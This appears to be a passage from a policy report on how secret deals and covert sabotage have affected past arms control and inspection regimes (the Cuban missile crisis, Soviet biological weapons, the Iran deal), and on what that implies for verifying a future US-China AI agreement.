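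Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that only nine American officials knew of the secret deal to trade the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. Secrecy made the trade much easier, because Turkey belonged to NATO and an open exchange would have suggested that Washington gave up its allies' defences under pressure.

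The secrecy also protected the Kennedys. When Khrushchev confirmed the arrangement in a private letter, Robert Kennedy gave the letter back. By Dobrynin's account, Kennedy said such a document "could cause irreparable harm to my political career in the future". The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how the president then misled three of his predecessors. He also helped edit a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, the adviser who had first urged a trade, of wanting to appease Moscow.

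The United States kept its promise in April 1963, when the air force, whose leaders did not know about the deal, dismantled the missiles in Turkey and others in Italy (National Security Archive, 2023). The secretaries of state and defence told Congress there had been no deal, and President Kennedy denied it to Italy's prime minister. Robert Kennedy's diary described the trade, but Theodore Sorensen, one of the nine, cut it from the published version. The surviving officials did not fully acknowledge the deal until 1989. For more than 25 years, Americans drew lessons about firmness from a crisis that had ended partly because their president made a concession.

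Hidden hostility had also affected the crisis itself. From late 1961 the CIA ran Operation Mongoose, a secret campaign that included sabotage in Cuba. Soviet and Cuban leaders knew of American attacks and feared an invasion, and that fear was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending the missiles. Most Americans did not know about the campaign, so the missiles looked unprovoked to them. This made a compromise harder to defend in public, which made the secret trade more attractive.

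An AI agreement could not work the same way. A few officials could order the removal of the missiles, and the Soviet Union could see whether they were removed. A limit on AI would have to last for years, and companies and inspectors could not carry it out without knowing about it. A secret bargain might be more useful as a first step, for example if both governments quietly stopped their sabotage while they negotiated a public treaty.

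### Protected channels for evidence

Secrecy can also help states enforce an agreement. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma" that governments face when their spies discover another state breaking the rules. Publishing the evidence might lead other countries to punish the violator, but it could also reveal how the spies got it. After Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders destroyed mass graves to remove the evidence.

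Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that can receive secret evidence, check it, and publish its conclusions without the sensitive details. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia set up such a system, and American intelligence then helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for keeping information confidential.

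*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tests the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. When the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. One would expect better protection to increase sharing, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to it because many other things affect whether a state builds one.

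Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that such a system has drawbacks. Governments can report their rivals' violations and stay silent about their friends'. The system also conflicts with the aim of making international organisations more open, and citizens have to trust conclusions based on evidence they cannot see.

This is a good argument for hiding how a government discovered a violation, but it does not support hiding an attack. The inspectors' rules and findings are public, so only the method of discovery stays secret. Under a policy of covert sabotage, a state could punish a suspected violator without showing its evidence to anyone.

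### How citizens judge secret talks

Americans seem to accept some reasons for diplomatic secrecy more readily than others. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick asked American adults about secrecy in security and economic agreements, then randomly varied the government's justification. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but they accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less readily when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

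A German experiment gives some idea of how much secrecy can reduce public support for an agreement. In July 2017 researchers asked 2,575 people to rate an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia. Some read that every proposal had been put online immediately, and others read that the public had seen nothing until the talks ended. The second group was about 20 percentage points less likely to rate the agreement positively, although the terms were the same. The difference was almost identical for a trade agreement and an environmental one.

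Legislators sometimes object to secrecy too. In 2012 the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, partly because governments had negotiated it in secret.

Governments could often justify private talks about AI with the more acceptable reasons for secrecy, since negotiators would need to discuss companies' technical secrets and security weaknesses. Governments would find it harder to justify hiding past sabotage from the legislators who must approve the agreement, because it would look like an attempt to avoid criticism. Neither experiment tested this. Participants judged secret talks, and might react more strongly to a secret attack on the country their government was negotiating with.

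### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. The US Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974. By then the Soviet Union had begun to expand its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

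In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British officials confronted Soviet leaders privately and did not tell the public, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev during other important negotiations. This discretion had some benefits. The nuclear arms talks continued, and in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. But it did not bring full access. Russia agreed to visits by American and British experts, which ended within a few years and never included its main military laboratories.

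The convention remains in force, but the exposure weakened confidence that states would keep such promises without inspections, and suspicion of Russia has never gone away. Negotiators tried to add a system of checks, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could reveal companies' secrets.

American deception may also have encouraged the Soviet violation. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American agencies had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. President Nixon had renounced such weapons in 1969. Nobody has shown that the false reports caused the Soviet decision, and Soviet leaders had other motives. But the operation gave them a reason to doubt American promises while the two countries were making a treaty that relied on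 trust.

An AI treaty without inspections would have the same weakness. AI developers, like biologists, often do work that could serve peaceful or hostile purposes, and a secret project can look like an ordinary one from the outside.

### The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal is the best evidence that covert sabotage does not always prevent an agreement. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme despite Stuxnet and the killings of its scientists. Secret meetings in Oman helped American and Iranian officials explore a bargain before opponents in either country could attack it. The main agreement was public, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying until after the United States withdrew in 2018.

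The agreement lacked durable support in the United States. President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". That September, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, two short of the 60 needed. They objected mostly to the deal's terms and to Iran's conduct, so there is little sign that hidden American or Israeli sabotage turned legislators against it.

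Public opinion on the Iran deal depended heavily on what people knew about it. The University of Maryland's *The Iran Deal* compares two surveys. One asked only for an initial reaction, and more people opposed the deal than supported it. The other explained the terms first and found solid majority support. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may have other causes, but it suggests that opinion on a complicated agreement is easy to change. The exposure of past attacks could also change it, perhaps in either direction.

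Sabotage did more obvious damage to inspections. In 2012 Iran's nuclear chief said that explosives had cut power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant, and that IAEA inspectors had asked to make an unannounced visit the next day. He suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the agency. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the agency's cameras. Iran suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras, and did not agree to replacements until December. The agency rejected this suggestion, but even if Iran only wanted an excuse for the delay, the sabotage provided one.

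Open attacks can do at least as much harm to later agreements as secret ones. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspections therefore depend on restraint as well as openness. If a government disclosed every attack, its legislators would not be caught by surprise, but the attacked state would be no more willing to let inspectors in.

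### Checking an AI agreement after sabotage

Patell and Guest explain that to trust a limit on American AI, a rival would need to be sure that the AI systems it knows about lack dangerous capabilities, or reliably refuse to use them, and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large numbers of AI chips, to show that nobody has built a hidden data centre. The technology for such checks is still immature.

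Existing proposals for AI agreements would give foreigners more information about AI projects, and sometimes physical access to them. A state that has suffered sabotage, or suspects it has, would have reasons to resist each proposal.

| Proposed check | What it could reveal | Why fear of sabotage would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Declared lists of chips and data centres | Undeclared computing power | The list would tell an attacker where to strike |
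| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Training that breaks the limit | The devices might contain malicious code |
| Security features built into chips | Use of the chips for banned work | The maker's government might be able to disable the chips |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Projects that managers are hiding | Managers might treat anyone who talks to inspectors as a spy |
| A confidential body for intelligence | Violations that only spies can detect | The spies might also be preparing an attack |

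In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. If China later discovered that American agencies had sabotaged its AI projects by other means, it would find Nvidia's denial harder to believe.

Patell and Guest also suggest a way to deter the United States from breaking a promise. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word, so deterrence would not depend on American voters punishing their leaders. Covert sabotage would complicate this arrangement, because the host would have to decide whether the United States was responsible for an attack that nobody had admitted to.

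The arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 offer a partial solution to the problem of spying. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered spy satellites without naming them. The United States did not publicly acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978, but senators could still debate and approve a treaty that relied on them. An AI agreement could allow spying that checks compliance and ban interference with the systems under inspection. It would also need to address hidden access to a rival's network, which can be used for either spying or sabotage.

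The two governments could also deal with past attacks before signing. Each could privately tell the other which intrusions to remove, and brief the legislators who would vote on the treaty. A short public statement that both countries had interfered with each other's AI projects, and had agreed to stop, would protect the treaty if the attacks were exposed later. The statement might lose the treaty some votes, and in the United States few votes are needed to defeat a treaty. But a treaty that could pass only because senators did not know about the attacks would be unlikely to survive once they found out.

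### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China are still at an early stage of making agreements on AI. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the incident channel. Neither announcement defines an incident, and their wording is almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

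Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

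Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

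None of these reported commitments includes inspections or limits on AI development, so they do not yet require much trust or a Senate vote. The September summit took place about two weeks after the American advisory on Chinese distillation, which shows that open grievances need not end diplomacy. An accusation that a government had wrecked a model might have been harder to set aside.

Hidden sabotage would especially damage the new incident channel. Suppose a Chinese model failed dangerously and Beijing used the channel to ask whether the United States had interfered. If it had, American officials could admit it, lie or refuse to answer. A lie might calm the crisis, as the experiments on denials suggest, but if China later discovered the truth, it would have little reason to believe an honest denial next time. Refusing to answer would probably look like a confession, unless officials also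 refused when they were innocent.

The officials who answer might not know about the attack and could pass on a false denial in good faith. Each government could prevent this by requiring its intelligence agencies to check any denial before it goes out. In the United States, Congress could also require the executive to send the intelligence committees a copy of every denial. Committee members who knew about the sabotage could then see that their government was lying to a nuclear power during a crisis, and object before the lie became the basis of an agreement.
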